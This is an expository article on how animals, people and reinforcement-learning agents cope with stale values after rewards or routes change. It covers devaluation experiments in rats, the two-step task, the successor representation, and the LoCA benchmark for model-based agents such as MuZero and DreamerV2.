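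In a second test, the researchers trained a model on 20,000 statements about 1,000 invented entities, such as "X contains Y", and on the reversed form of all but 200 of those statements. The model could reverse a statement in its prompt, but it almost never produced the 200 missing reversals from memory.

The maze test copies Tolman's setting more directly. Each maze contained 20 objects. During training the agent had to find 15 of them, and it walked past the other five many times but never had to go to them. When the researchers then sent it to one of those five, it did much worse than on the familiar goals, whether it had learned from reward or by copying optimal routes. The reward-trained agents also had to reconstruct what they saw as part of their training, so they hadn't simply learned to ignore the other objects.

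For each test, Lampinen and colleagues also trained a version with access to stored past episodes. Its input included at least one episode with the information it needed, usually among some irrelevant ones. This version solved nearly all of the latent cases on the codebooks and the reversals. In the mazes, it did significantly better than the agent without memory, but still far worse than on the goals from training. Lampinen and colleagues compare the stored episodes with the hippocampus, a brain region whose damage impairs latent learning in rats in some experiments but not in all.

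Stored episodes were not enough on their own. Models that had never practised using information within a single training example reached only about 12% on the missing reversals and 6% on the unused codebook entries, even when given the right episode. The researchers also chose the relevant episodes themselves, so it is unclear how well a system could find them unaided, which is a large part of the problem in practice.

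The networks' failures concern a step before stale values arise, since nothing in these tests changed during or after training. If the reward in one of those mazes moved to an object the agent had only walked past, replay or planning could direct the agent there only if it had kept a usable record of the object's location. Training on the old goals did little to encourage keeping such a record.

There are also limits to how far the result generalizes. When the researchers built a set of facts with strong regularities, such as similar entities sharing most of their attributes, a model without stored episodes answered many reversed questions well because it could guess from the pattern. Earlier work that they cite found that language models sometimes combine facts from separate training documents, though usually with low accuracy. The networks were also small and trained on artificial data,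 which makes their failures easy to interpret but provides little evidence of how often such failures occur in much larger models.

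## Revaluation experiments in animals and people

Maze studies never settled whether a rat runs to food because it knows where the food is or because it has learned to make certain turns in response to the maze. In the early 1980s psychologists studied the same question using a simpler act, pressing a lever, and a test called outcome devaluation. The experimenter trains an animal to press for a food, then makes the food unattractive while the lever is unavailable, and finally returns the lever and counts the presses.

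This is reward revaluation, and the rat is in the same position as the two-arm agent placed in the last room on the left. The rat has learned that pressing brings pellets and, on a separate occasion, that the pellets are bad. It will press less only if it can combine the two facts.

### Why the test gives no food

Experimenters usually devalue the food by pairing it with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes the animal feel sick, or by letting the animal eat its fill. They then test the animal in extinction, meaning that pressing the lever delivers no food.

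If the lever still delivered pellets during the test, a rat with only cached values would press it, eat a nauseating pellet, and lower the value of pressing by an ordinary TD update. After a few presses it would behave like a rat that had worked out the consequences in advance. Withholding the pellets prevents this learning. The rat still learns that pressing no longer produces food. With a cached value of 1 and a step size of 0.1, ten unrewarded presses lower the value to 0.35. But the value falls equally fast in control rats whose food is still good, so a difference between the groups must come from what the rats knew before the test.

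A final test, called reacquisition, brings the pellets back to confirm that the rats dislike them. Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, points out that pressing may drop at this stage either because the rat expected the bad pellet or because the pellet punished a habit.

### The first results

Adams's first attempt, in 1980, favoured the stimulus-response theory. Rats had five sessions of pressing for sucrose pellets. In one session every press earned a pellet, and in the other four a press earned one at most about once a minute. After Adams made the pellets nauseating, the rats pressed as much in the extinction test as the controls did. They pressed less when the pellets were available again, so the treatment had worked.

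A year later Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, found the opposite. Hungry rats pressed a lever for one food and received a different food for free. One group then acquired an aversion to the food it had worked for, and the control group acquired an aversion to the free food. In the extinction test, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less. Both groups had been sick and had lost a food they liked, and reacquisition tests showed that the two aversions were about equally strong. A general dislike of the box can't explain the difference, so the rats must have known which food the lever produced.

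The contrast between the two studies suggested that the kind or amount of training matters. According to Nelson, the rats that adjusted had earned 50 pellets when every press produced one and 50 more when about one press in nine did.

### Overtraining

Adams directly tested the effect of the amount of training in 1982. The table combines three of his experiments, as Nelson describes them. The press counts follow from the pellets earned and the reinforcement schedule.

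| Training | Presses, about | Pellets earned | Pressed less after the food was spoiled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every press pays | 100 | 100 | Yes |
| Every press pays | 500 | 500 | No |
| Mostly one press in nine pays, over 2 days | 500 | 100 | Yes |
| The same, over 10 days | 500 | 100 | No |
| Mostly one press in ten pays | 550 | 100 | Yes |
| The same, for many more sessions | 4,550 | 500 | No |
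| Many free pellets, otherwise like the 550-press group | 550 | 100 | No |

The first two rows show the overtraining result, which textbooks usually give alone. After 500 pellets, the rats kept pressing for a food that had made them ill. They pressed less once the pellets were available again, so they had learned the aversion, but until then they seem to have acted on a stale value.

The other rows make "more training" harder to define. Rats that had pressed about 500 times adjusted only sometimes, as did rats that had earned 100 pellets. Spreading the sessions over more days and giving rats pellets they had not worked for each made their behaviour less flexible.

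Dickinson argued in 1985 that whether an animal adjusts when food loses its value depends on whether it still experiences a link between how much it presses and how much food it gets. A rat that always presses at a steady rate never sees what happens when it slows down. This also explains a difference that Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams had found in 1983. On a ratio schedule, each press has a certain probability of producing a pellet, so pressing twice as fast brings twice as many pellets. On an interval schedule, a press produces a pellet only after some time has passed, so pressing faster brings hardly any more. After the same modest amount of training, rats on ratio schedules adjusted when the food was devalued, and rats on interval schedules did not. The difference remained in further groups matched for how often a press produced a pellet or for the time between pellets.

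Overtraining does not always make behaviour insensitive to devaluation. Colwill and Rescorla trained rats on several responses for different rewards and found that the heavily practised response was just as sensitive to devaluation as the less practised one. Dickinson and others replied that a rat with several responses available keeps varying its behaviour, and so keeps noticing what each action produces.

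Nelson's own experiments support the idea that predictability is the deciding factor. Overtrained rats became sensitive to the food's value again when the schedule or size of the reward had changed. A change that the animal experiences can therefore make it reconsider an action it would otherwise repeat, while devaluing the food away from the lever does not have this effect.

### Two estimates of the same action

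In 2005, Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan described these results in terms of reinforcement learning. They proposed that the brain keeps a cached value for an action, can also compute one from a model, and follows whichever estimate is less uncertain at the time.

Early in training, the computed value is more reliable because a model makes better use of a few observations. With long training, the cached value becomes precise, while looking ahead through a model still adds some error at each step, so control moves from the model to the cache. In a task with several actions and foods, the rat has less experience of each action and the cache takes longer to become reliable, which fits Colwill and Rescorla's result.

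The theory also explains why a well-trained animal trusts a badly wrong value. The animal judges how reliable the cached value is from its past experience with the lever, and it has had none since the food was spoiled. When a change is not observed, or is observed but not propagated to the cached value, the animal's confidence becomes outdated along with the value.

Lesion experiments in rats support the claim that both kinds of control exist side by side. Nelson reviews experiments in which damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, kept rats sensitive to the value of the food even after training that normally produces habits. Damage to the neighbouring dorsomedial striatum had the opposite effect. In another experiment, when researchers temporarily switched off part of the prefrontal cortex in overtrained rats, the rats adjusted to the devalued food again. They evidently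 still knew what the lever produced, although that knowledge had stopped controlling their behaviour.

### The two-step task

Devaluation gives one measurement per animal, but a task for people that Daw and colleagues published in 2011 measures the same thing on every trial. The person first chooses between two options, A and B. A leads to a green screen 70% of the time and to a purple screen 30% of the time, and B does the reverse. On either screen the person chooses again and may win money. The chances of winning drift slowly, so there is always something to learn.

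Suppose the best option on each screen has a value of 0.5. The person chooses A, lands on purple by the rarer route, and wins. With a step size of 0.2, the winning option rises to 0.6. A planner reasons that B is the better way to reach purple:

$$Q(A) = 0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.53 \qquad Q(B) = 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.57$$

When A leads to a win through the rarer transition, a model-based learner switches to B. A model-free learner with eligibility traces credits the win to A and chooses A again. After the more common transition, both learners make the same choice.

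| Last trial | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, won | Repeats | Repeats |
| Usual screen, lost | Switches | Switches |
| Rarer screen, won | Repeats | Switches |
| Rarer screen, lost | Switches | Repeats |

People's choices showed both patterns. They were more likely to repeat their first choice after a win, and this effect depended on whether that choice had led to its usual screen. Daw and colleagues concluded that people mix cached and computed values.

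The task has become a standard tool, but it does not test stale values as directly as devaluation does. Every trial starts at the first choice, so the cached values there get regular corrections. The estimated mixture of model-based and model-free choices is also in doubt. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare reported in 2020 that people who received clearer instructions were almost entirely model-based, so some apparently model-free choices may come from people who misunderstood the task. A learner that caches something other than value can also produce the model-based pattern without planning.

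### Storing expected visits instead of values

The successor representation, which Dayan proposed in 1993, stores how often the agent expects to be in each state from now on, and keeps the rewards in a separate list. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, a modelling paper, defines it as follows. The paper's formula for the entry from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

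$$M^\pi(s,s') = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, I(S_t = s') \,\Big|\, S_0 = s\Big]$$

Here $I(S_t = s')$ is 1 if the agent is in state $s'$ at time $t$ and 0 otherwise, so $M$ is a count of future visits in which later visits weigh less. The value of a state is then

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_{s'} M^\pi(s,s')\,R(s')$$

where $R(s')$ is the reward to expect in $s'$. *Reward Bases*, a paper on how the brain might handle several types of reward, reaches the same matrix from the one-step transition probabilities $T$. It adds up where the agent is now, where it will be after one move, after two moves and so on, giving $M = I + \gamma T + \gamma^2 T^2 + \cdots$. In this sum $I$ is the identity matrix, which stands for the agent's present position.

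In the two-arm example with no discounting, the entry for the left door is one visit to the left end and none to the right end. The entry for the right door is the reverse. With a reward of 4 at the left end and 2 at the right, the doors are worth 4 and 2. The experimenter then puts the agent in the last room on the left, where it learns that the reward at the left end is now 1, and it changes that one number in its list of rewards. The left door is now worth $1 \times 1 + 0 \times 2 = 1$, so the agent goes right on the next run without having walked the left arm again or looked ahead through the rooms.

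Suppose instead that the payoffs stay at 4 and 2 but the two arms swap ends. The experimenter puts the agent in the last room of each arm until it has learned where that room now leads. The stored visits for those two rooms are now correct, but the entry for the left door still has one visit to the end that pays 4. The agent goes left because of this stale visit count, rather than a stale value.

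The agent can learn visit counts with a TD update, in which being in $s'$ takes the place of the reward:

$$M(S_t,s') \leftarrow M(S_t,s') + \alpha\big[\,I(S_t = s') + \gamma M(S_{t+1},s') - M(S_t,s')\,\big]$$

As with cached values, the correction moves back through the arm one room per walk. Here it doesn't lead to the right choice, because each walk lowers the left door's value towards 2 but never below it, while the right door, which now leads to the 4, keeps its old value of 2. Unless the agent explores, it will always go left.

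The visit counts also depend on the agent's habits. Suppose the left door instead leads to a hall with a red room that gives a reward of 3 and a blue room that gives none, and the right door leads to a reward of 4. The agent has always picked red in the hall. If the blue room's reward rises to 10 and the agent learns this while standing in the hall, it will pick blue. But its stored counts for the left door still contain one visit to red and none to blue, so it values the left door at 3 and chooses the right door. Researchers call this policy revaluation because the agent's expectation of its own behaviour is out of date.

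How people would learn such counts is still unclear. *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior* notes that researchers have often assumed the TD rule without establishing it.

### Changed rewards and changed routes in people

An experimenter can therefore tell the three kinds of learner apart by changing either the payoffs or the routes. Without repeating the whole journey, model-free learners should adjust to neither change, model-based learners should adjust equally well to both, and learners with a successor representation should adjust only to changed payoffs.

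Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, tested 58 people in 20 short games, each with three phases. In the first phase, participants watched two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a reward, and learned which starting picture led to the larger reward. In the second phase, the sequences began at the middle picture. In some games the rewards at the end had swapped, and in others the last pictures had swapped, so that each middle picture now led to the other ending. Either change made the other starting picture the better one. In a third type of game, nothing changed. In the last phase, participants again rated which starting picture they preferred, not having seen the starting pictures since the first phase.

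| Comparison of how far preferences shifted | $t$, with 57 degrees of freedom | Average difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Changed reward against no change | 10.14 | 1.3 |
| Changed route against no change | 9.05 | 1.2 |
| Changed reward against changed route | 2.89 | 0.4 |

The last column divides each $t$ by the square root of 58, which gives the average difference in standard deviations across people. People adjusted to both changes, which rules out a purely model-free learner. They adjusted significantly less to a changed route than to changed rewards, which neither a purely model-based learner nor a mixture of model-based and model-free learning predicts. A pure successor representation predicts no adjustment to a changed route, but people made most of the adjustment. If the individual differences follow a normal distribution, about one person in three did at least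 as well with changed routes as with changed rewards.

Momennejad and colleagues explained the pattern with a combination of the successor representation and model-based planning. Consistent with this, people took longer to answer after a route change than after a reward change, as they would if they had to plan when their stored expectations no longer worked.

However, people might simply learn new rewards faster than new routes. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, a later study that gave 130 low-risk drinkers a multi-stage task of this kind, includes a simulated model-based learner that does this, with a step size of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for routes. After three observations of a change, this learner has corrected 99.9% of the error in a reward but only about 66% of the error in a route. It would therefore do worse after route changes than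 after reward changes, even though it stores no visit counts.

Momennejad and colleagues have two answers to this objection. In the second phase of their first experiment, participants reached the learning target no earlier for rewards than for routes. Their second experiment, in which people moved through the rooms of a castle, included a policy revaluation condition. Only payoffs changed in this condition, so a planner that learns payoffs quickly should have no trouble, while a successor representation should fail. People again adapted best when the new payoffs lay where their old choices already led.

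Much of the earlier evidence for planning does not distinguish it from a successor representation. Momennejad and colleagues point out that a successor representation can also explain behavior in devaluation tests, latent learning experiments and the two-step task.

People can also adapt to changed routes when they know the area well. Fakhari, Khodadadi and Busemeyer (2017), in *The detour problem in a stochastic environment*, adapted Tolman and Honzik's blocked-path experiment for a 4-by-7 grid with hidden walls and penalty squares. In the first experiment, participants had 120 practice trials with random starts and goals, and all 19 included in the analysis had learned the best path before any paths were blocked. On a third of the later trials, an "accident" closed that path. The best detour was then a long route worth 48 points on average, while the shortest remaining route was worth about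 39 because it crossed a square that usually took away 75 points.

Fakhari and colleagues fitted 12 models to the trials without accidents and used the fitted parameters to predict the detours. Model-based learning did best. This is consistent with the picture experiment, in which people also replanned after most route changes. Practice with many starts and goals favours learning a map over one set of habits, and the participants knew that accidents could happen.

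### Rest and replay

People could also correct their cached values or visit counts before they need them, by updating them in the background as Dyna does.

Samuel Gershman, Arthur Markman and Ross Otto ran a three-phase experiment in 2014 in which rewards changed near the end of a sequence. A distracting second task during the learning phases made people worse at changing their first choice later, but a short rest before the test reduced this effect. The rest shouldn't help if people worked everything out at the moment of choice, so the result suggests that they use spare time to update the values of earlier choices with the new reward. The choices alone can't show what people were thinking during the rest.

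In 2018, Momennejad, Otto, Daw and Kenneth Norman looked for replay directly. They scanned people's brains during a similar task and trained a program to recognise the brain activity associated with the earlier states. People whose activity during rest showed more signs of those states were more likely to revise their first choice afterwards. This is a correlation, and people who would have revised their choice anyway might also think about the task more during rest. Together, the studies make a reasonable case that replay helps people revalue. The rest manipulation provides the causal evidence, and the scans provide a plausible mechanism.

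### Do people form habits by overtraining?

The overtraining result in rats has been hard to reproduce in people. A 2009 study by Elizabeth Tricomi, Bernard Balleine and John O'Doherty found that people with three days of practice kept pressing a button for a snack they had eaten their fill of, while people with one day of practice pressed less. But in 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments in which extra training did not make people insensitive to a devalued outcome.

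One reply is that a few days of button pressing cannot create a habit strong enough to override deliberation, especially when the test gives people time to think. Robert Hardwick and colleagues tested this in 2019 by teaching people which key to press for each symbol and then changing some of the pairings. When people had to respond almost at once, those with long practice often made the old response. With a little more time, they responded correctly. Practice had created a habit that deliberation normally hid. But this habit linked a symbol to a movement, and was not an outdated estimate of reward.

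Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig argued in *Habits without Values* (2019) that all habits may be of this kind. In their theory an action becomes habitual because the animal has repeated it in a situation, whatever it earned. Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents*, use a rule based on this theory to give simulated characters everyday habits. The drive towards an action $a$ is

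$$U(a) = w^G Q(a) + w^H H(a)$$

where $Q$ is a value computed from the expected outcome, $H$ is the strength of the habit, and the weights add up to 1.

A rule like this can reproduce the overtraining result without any cached value. Suppose both weights are 0.5 and each press closes 1% of the gap between the habit strength and its maximum of 1. The rat also has an alternative action with a value of 0.8 and no habit strength, so the drive towards it is 0.4. Once the pellet is worth 0, the drive to press is about 0.32 after 100 presses and 0.50 after 500, so a rat trained for 100 presses stops pressing and a rat trained for 500 continues.

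The results from Adams's other groups are hard to explain with this simple version. Two groups of rats pressed about 500 times for the same number of pellets, but only the group that did so over ten days became insensitive to devaluation. Free pellets, which the rats got without pressing, also had an effect. A theory based on repetition would have to assume that habits grow faster when practice is spread out, and it would need another explanation for the free pellets. The cached-value theory also has trouble with the free pellets, because a pellet that arrives without a press gives the rat no reason to raise the value of pressing. Dickinson's idea that the rats lose track of the link between pressing and food explains both results better, but it doesn't specify what then drives the pressing.

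The two theories also make different predictions about what would stop the pressing. If a rat presses because of a cached value, it should stop once it has eaten enough bad pellets at the lever, since each one lowers the estimate. If repetition alone drives the pressing, bad pellets don't change the habit itself, and the rat stops only if its computed value outweighs the habit or it practises something else instead. Adams's overtrained rats did press less in the reacquisition test. This fits the cached-value theory, but it also fits a mixture of habit and goal-directed control in which tasting the bad pellet makes the goal-directed part influence behaviour again.

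## The local change test for deep model-based agents

A devaluation experiment tests whether a rat can combine what it learned at the lever with what it learned about the food elsewhere. In 2020, Van Seijen and colleagues built an equivalent test for computer programs, called the Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) setup. At the time, researchers usually judged model-based agents by how little experience they needed to learn a single task. An agent can score well on that measure because it explores effectively or has a good representation of its surroundings, so a good score doesn't show that it uses its model to spread new information.

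### Two ends and a one-way passage

The environment has two terminal states on opposite sides. One gives a reward of 4 at first and 1 later, while the other always gives 2. A one-way passage surrounds the state whose reward changes, and an agent that starts inside this zone can't leave before the episode ends.

In the original version, an experiment has three phases:

1. The experimenters train the agent from starting points all over the environment, with the changed end paying 4, until its values and its model have settled.
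2. They lower the payoff to 1 and start every run inside the zone, so the agent sees the new payoff many times but sees nothing else.
3. They leave the payoff at 1 and let the agent start all over the environment again.

The main test environment was a grid of 25 by 4 squares with $\gamma = 0.97$. At that discount rate, a reward of 4 is worth more than a reward of 2 as long as it is no more than 22 moves further away, because $0.97^{22}$ is slightly above one half. The best route from nearly every square therefore leads to the changed end before the drop and to the fixed end afterwards, when the fixed end gives twice the reward of the changed one.

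To make this switch during the second phase, an agent has to keep what it knows about the rest of the grid, replace one payoff, and work out how that changes the value of squares it hasn't seen since the drop.

### The regret score

In the third phase, van Seijen and colleagues paused learning at regular intervals and started the agent ten times from roughly the middle of the grid. They recorded the share of these runs, $f_i$ at the $i$-th pause, in which it reached the fixed end within 40 moves. If $\Delta_{train}$ is the number of training moves between two pauses, the score is

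$$\text{regret} = \sum_{i=0}^{\infty}(1-f_i)\cdot\Delta_{train}$$

Suppose the pauses come every 500 moves and the shares are 0, 0, 0.5, and then 1 at every later pause. The regret is $500 \times (1 + 1 + 0.5) = 1{,}250$, roughly the number of training moves the agent needed before it started heading for the fixed end. An agent that does so from the first pause has a regret of 0.

The grid experiment compared two planners with two model-free learners. The full planner recomputed all its values from its model at every move. The weak planner learned the same kind of model but updated only the value of the square it was on. One model-free learner used Q-learning, and the other used Sarsa with eligibility traces ($\lambda = 0.95$). Sarsa resembles Q-learning but updates towards the value of the action the agent takes next. Van Seijen and colleagues also ran each learner without the first two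 phases, so it had to learn the new task from scratch.

| Learner | Regret from scratch (thousands of moves) | LoCA regret (thousands of moves) |
|---|---|---|
| Full planner | 7.29 | 0.00 |
| Full planner, step size a tenth as large | 78.79 | 0.00 |
| Full planner, five times as many states | 32.98 | 0.00 |
| Weak planner | 10.25 | 1.72 |
| Weak planner, ten times as many states | 85.61 | 15.67 |
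| Sarsa | 30.09 | 14.92 |
| Q-learning | 68.25 | 39.52 |

The rows with extra states mimic an agent that hasn't learned to ignore irrelevant details. Van Seijen and colleagues gave each square a random number that had no effect on anything, so the agent had to learn about every combination of square and number separately.

The full planner with the small step size learned more slowly from scratch than Q-learning, but its LoCA regret was still 0. Slow model learning doesn't affect LoCA regret here because the first two phases give the agent all the time it needs. Comparing regret when learning from scratch is much less useful. Sarsa, which has no model, and the full planner with extra states, which plans with one, had similar regrets in that setting (30.09 and 32.98).

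The score is harder to interpret for agents between these extremes. The weak planner with extra states had a LoCA regret of 15.67, about the same as Sarsa's 14.92. An agent with a correct model and poor planning can therefore get about the same score as an agent with no model.

### Models that predict several steps ahead

The weak planner used a one-step model, which predicts the next square and reward for each action. Some agents learn to predict several steps ahead, which moves reward information back faster. Van Seijen and colleagues compared one-step, two-step and five-step models, each with the same weak planning.

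| Model | Regret from scratch (thousands of moves) | LoCA regret (thousands of moves) |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 42.98 | 1.68 |
| Two steps | 40.25 | 24.87 |
| Five steps | 34.51 | 34.77 |

The longer models learned a new task faster but adapted far worse. The five-step agent had the same regret as when it started from scratch, so it gained nothing from its earlier training.

A prediction for several steps ahead depends on what the agent does after the first step. For example, in a long corridor with rooms numbered from the changed end, starting with room 1 next to it, an agent trained with the payoff of 4 walks towards room 1 from almost everywhere. If it steps the other way from room 10, it enters room 11, turns round, and is back in room 10 after two steps, so a two-step model records that stepping away from the changed end leaves the agent where it was. In a five-step model, the same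 action leads to room 7, and stepping towards the changed end leads to room 5. Both actions seem to take the agent to the end that now pays 1.

A one-step model records only that the step leads to room 11. The planner can link these records, from room 10 to 11 to 12 and so on, to find the route to the fixed end even though the agent has rarely walked it.

The successor representation has the same weakness in this test, because its visit counts also assume the agent follows its old policy. It handled the dropped payoff in the two-arm example only because the agent had no choices after the door. In the corridor, the agent can turn round in every room, so the counts for stepping away from the changed end still mostly reflect the agent turning back towards it.

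### MuZero on Mountain Car

MuZero was one of the strongest game-playing programs when van Seijen and colleagues tested it, with record results on Atari video games. It learns a model of rewards and of its own internal summary of the situation, and searches ahead with that model before each move. Where the search stops, it uses a cached value.

The test used Mountain Car, in which a cart's engine is too weak to climb a hill directly, so the cart has to rock back and forth to build up speed. The top of the hill was the changed end, and the bottom of the valley, which the cart had to reach at almost no speed, was the fixed end. Near the top, every action pushed the cart uphill, so this region served as the one-way passage.

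MuZero's best LoCA regret was 2.24 thousand moves, against 7.30 for Sarsa. The five other settings with published scores also beat Sarsa, with regrets from 2.46 to 6.12, but none came close to 0. With much more random exploration in its search, MuZero no longer settled on the correct policy. Van Seijen and colleagues chose the best setting by its LoCA regret, so the 2.24 is somewhat optimistic. With that setting, MuZero learned from scratch more slowly than Sarsa (15.21 against 12.55), so its advantage came from what it carried over from the earlier phases.

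PlaNet, another agent with a learned model, never learned to solve a version of the task with continuous actions, so it got no score. This was probably because of the distance, since either end is 80 to 120 moves away and PlaNet had previously succeeded on tasks of about 10 to 15 moves.

The reason MuZero fell short is less certain. Van Seijen and colleagues suspected that parts of it depend on the policy it followed in training, as the two-step and five-step models do. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) later supported this. It found that MuZero's model was poor at evaluating policies it had not seen, and that MuZero compensated by biasing its search towards actions for which the model was more accurate. This bias helps while the task stays the same, but after a local change the best route is one the old policy avoided, so the bias would tend to keep the agent on its old route.

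Another explanation is that the cached values are stale. MuZero saves the value it computed for each situation in its replay buffer and later trains its value network on returns that include those saved values. During the second phase it collects new experience only inside the zone, so the saved values for everywhere else still reflect a payoff of 4. The search in this test uses 50 simulated steps per move, so it can't reach an end 80 moves away and has to rely on cached values. Both explanations may be right, and the experiment can't separate them.

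### From a graded score to pass or fail

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues revised the test in 2022, in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*. They objected that the regret score depended heavily on where the evaluation runs started and how many moves the agent had to reach the fixed end. They also objected that in an environment with random moves, even a perfect agent sometimes drifts into the wrong end, so its regret isn't guaranteed to be 0.

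Their main objection was to measuring training in the third phase. In that phase the agent sees the whole environment again, so almost any learning agent will eventually adapt. How fast it adapts depends on exploration and representation as well as on the model. A regret of 0 therefore has a clear meaning, but the difference between regrets of 5 and 10 is weak evidence about model-based learning.

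In every phase, the revised test measures the agent's average return from starting points all over the environment. An agent passes if its return is close to the best possible in the first phase and again in the second, while it is still training only inside the zone. It fails if it did well in the first phase but not in the second. The test is inconclusive for an agent that never learned the original task. The third phase becomes an optional check on whether the agent can learn the new task at all, since some agents reduce their exploration or step size over time and so can't adapt to any change.

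Wan and colleagues then compared three nearly identical planners in a version of the grid where a quarter of all moves went in a random direction. After each move, the first planner used a one-step model to recompute the value of a random square. The second also used a one-step model but recomputed the value of its current square, as the weak planner of 2020 did. The third recomputed the value of a random square using a two-step model.

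All three learned the original task about equally well, but only the planner with random squares and a one-step model passed. The weak planner's regret of 1.72 in the 2020 test had made it look almost ideal. It had not adapted during the second phase of that test either, but it corrected itself quickly once it could move around the whole grid again.

### Why a half-adapted planner did worse than Sarsa

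Both planners that failed mostly moved back and forth during the second phase and earned less than Sarsa, which kept collecting the reward of 1.

In the corridor, this can happen to the planner that recomputes only its current square. Suppose the zone is rooms 1 to 3. With $\gamma = 0.97$, the cached values before the drop are 4 in room 1 and about 3.65, 3.54 and 3.43 in rooms 4, 5 and 6. Training inside the zone lowers the values of rooms 1 to 3 to 1, 0.97 and 0.94, but doesn't change the values of the other rooms.

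Now the experimenters freeze learning and start the agent in room 4. It uses its model to look one step ahead:

$$\text{enter room 3: } 0.97 \times 0.94 \approx 0.91 \qquad\qquad \text{back to room 5: } 0.97 \times 3.54 \approx 3.43$$

The agent goes back to room 5. From there, returning to room 4 is worth $0.97 \times 3.65 \approx 3.54$ and going on to room 6 is worth only about 3.33, so it returns to room 4. It repeats this until the run times out.

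Sarsa never makes this comparison. In room 4 it looks up the stored value of entering the zone, which is still 3.65 because the agent hasn't taken that step since the drop, so it walks in. The planner looks just far enough ahead to detect that the zone has become worse, but its stale values everywhere else keep leading it back to the zone's edge, so it acts less consistently than an agent whose values are all stale.

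A low score in the second phase therefore doesn't always mean that an agent learned less about the change. Sarsa got a higher return by ignoring the new payoff than the planner did by using it in only part of the corridor.

### PlaNet and DreamerV2

Wan and colleagues also tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, which both learn a neural network model from images. PlaNet uses its model to compare many candidate action sequences each time it chooses an action. DreamerV2 trains its policy and values on imaginary experience that its model generates in the background.

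The task was a version of Reacher, in which an agent controls an arm of two connected bars and tries to hold the tip on a target. The agent sees only a 64-by-64-pixel image. Wan and colleagues fixed two targets in opposite corners and put a one-way passage around one of them. Each run lasted 1,000 moves, and the agent earned reward for every move with the tip on a target.

Each agent came in two versions. One kept all its experience in a large replay buffer. The other started each phase with an empty buffer, which the experimenters filled with 50 runs of random behaviour. Clearing the buffer requires knowing when the task has changed, which an agent normally has to find out for itself. After a search over the main settings, neither version of either agent adapted in the second phase.

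With the full buffer, the learned models still predicted too high a reward at the changed target at the end of the second phase, and even of the third, because they kept training on old experience. The agents also did badly in the third phase, when they could see everything again. DreamerV2 did not leave the worse target even when Wan and colleagues trained it for much longer.

A simple calculation shows how persistent this can be. If a share $f$ of the stored visits to the changed end still contain a payoff of 4 and the rest contain 1, a model trained to minimise its average squared error predicts

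$$4f + 1\,(1-f) = 1 + 3f$$

This falls below 2, the reward at the fixed end, only when $f$ is less than one third, so the agent needs more than two new visits for every old one before its model ranks the two ends correctly. A well-trained agent has many old visits because it kept going to that target late in training.

With the cleared buffer, the models predicted the new reward at the changed target correctly, but their predictions for the rest of the environment were completely wrong. All new training examples came from inside the zone, and the networks overwrote what they had learned about everything outside it. This is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned about some inputs while training on others.

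Wan and colleagues summed up these results as four failure modes:

| What goes wrong | Where it appeared |
|---|---|
| The agent updates values only for states it is visiting | The planner that recomputed its current square, and probably MuZero |
| The model's predictions assume the old policy | The planner with a two-step model |
| A large replay buffer keeps training the model on old rewards | PlaNet and DreamerV2 with the full buffer |
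| Without old experience, the network forgets places the agent no longer visits | PlaNet and DreamerV2 with the cleared buffer |

Agents can avoid the problems in the first two rows by recomputing values everywhere and using a one-step model. Buffer size creates a tradeoff between the problems in the last two rows, because a larger buffer means more outdated rewards and a smaller one means more forgetting.

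Wan and colleagues tested a neural network version of Dyna on Mountain Car, looking for an intermediate buffer size that would work. They also tried drawing half of each training batch from moves that had earned a reward. The best combination, a large buffer with the extra rewarded moves, still produced a poor policy after the drop. When they trained the model for longer in the second phase, it eventually forgot the reward at the fixed end entirely, so the agent had no reason to go there, however well it planned.

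### Newer agents

The results for MuZero, PlaNet and DreamerV2 date from 2020 to 2022, and later work has repeated parts of the test. Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) showed in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* that PlaNet and DreamerV2 can adapt if they store their experience differently, so their failures are not inherent to agents with learned models.

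*Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) made the test harder. In one variant, the rewards vary at random around 4, 2 and 1. In another, the zone also becomes slippery after the reward drops, so the dynamics change too. Another version of Reacher moves both targets to new places in every run. The unmodified agents again learned the original task and failed after the drop.

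DreamerV3, the next version, learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings, but there seems to be no published result for it on the local change test. Alver and colleagues refer to all three Dreamer versions together, and they ran their unmodified agent with the settings from the 2023 study of DreamerV2, so their result is not a clear test of DreamerV3. The review *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, October 2026) still relies on the 2022 results for PlaNet and DreamerV2 when it discusses LoCA.

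Other experiments suggest that DreamerV3 still has problems with replay. *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (Yang, 2026) trained it to make a simulated figure walk, then doubled gravity or halved the strength of the motors. Between 30,000 and 90,000 frames after the change, an agent that kept training with its old buffer had an average return of 256 under doubled gravity and 173 with weak motors, compared with about 900 before. An agent that discarded its learned dynamics and relearned them from scratch reached about 440 in both cases. The old experience therefore held the agent below the level it could reach by relearning the dynamics.

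The size of the change mattered. When Yang raised gravity by only 50%, the agent with its old buffer recovered to about 900 without help, because much of its experience was still valid. The evidence is limited to one walking task and three runs, all continued from the same trained agent. The runs ended 90,000 frames after the change, so the agent might have recovered later.

Forgetting also persists in DreamerV3. Meinert and colleagues cite a study called ARROW, in which DreamerV3 lost much of its skill at earlier Atari games as it learned new ones. It lost more than a method that used the same amount of memory but a different replay scheme.

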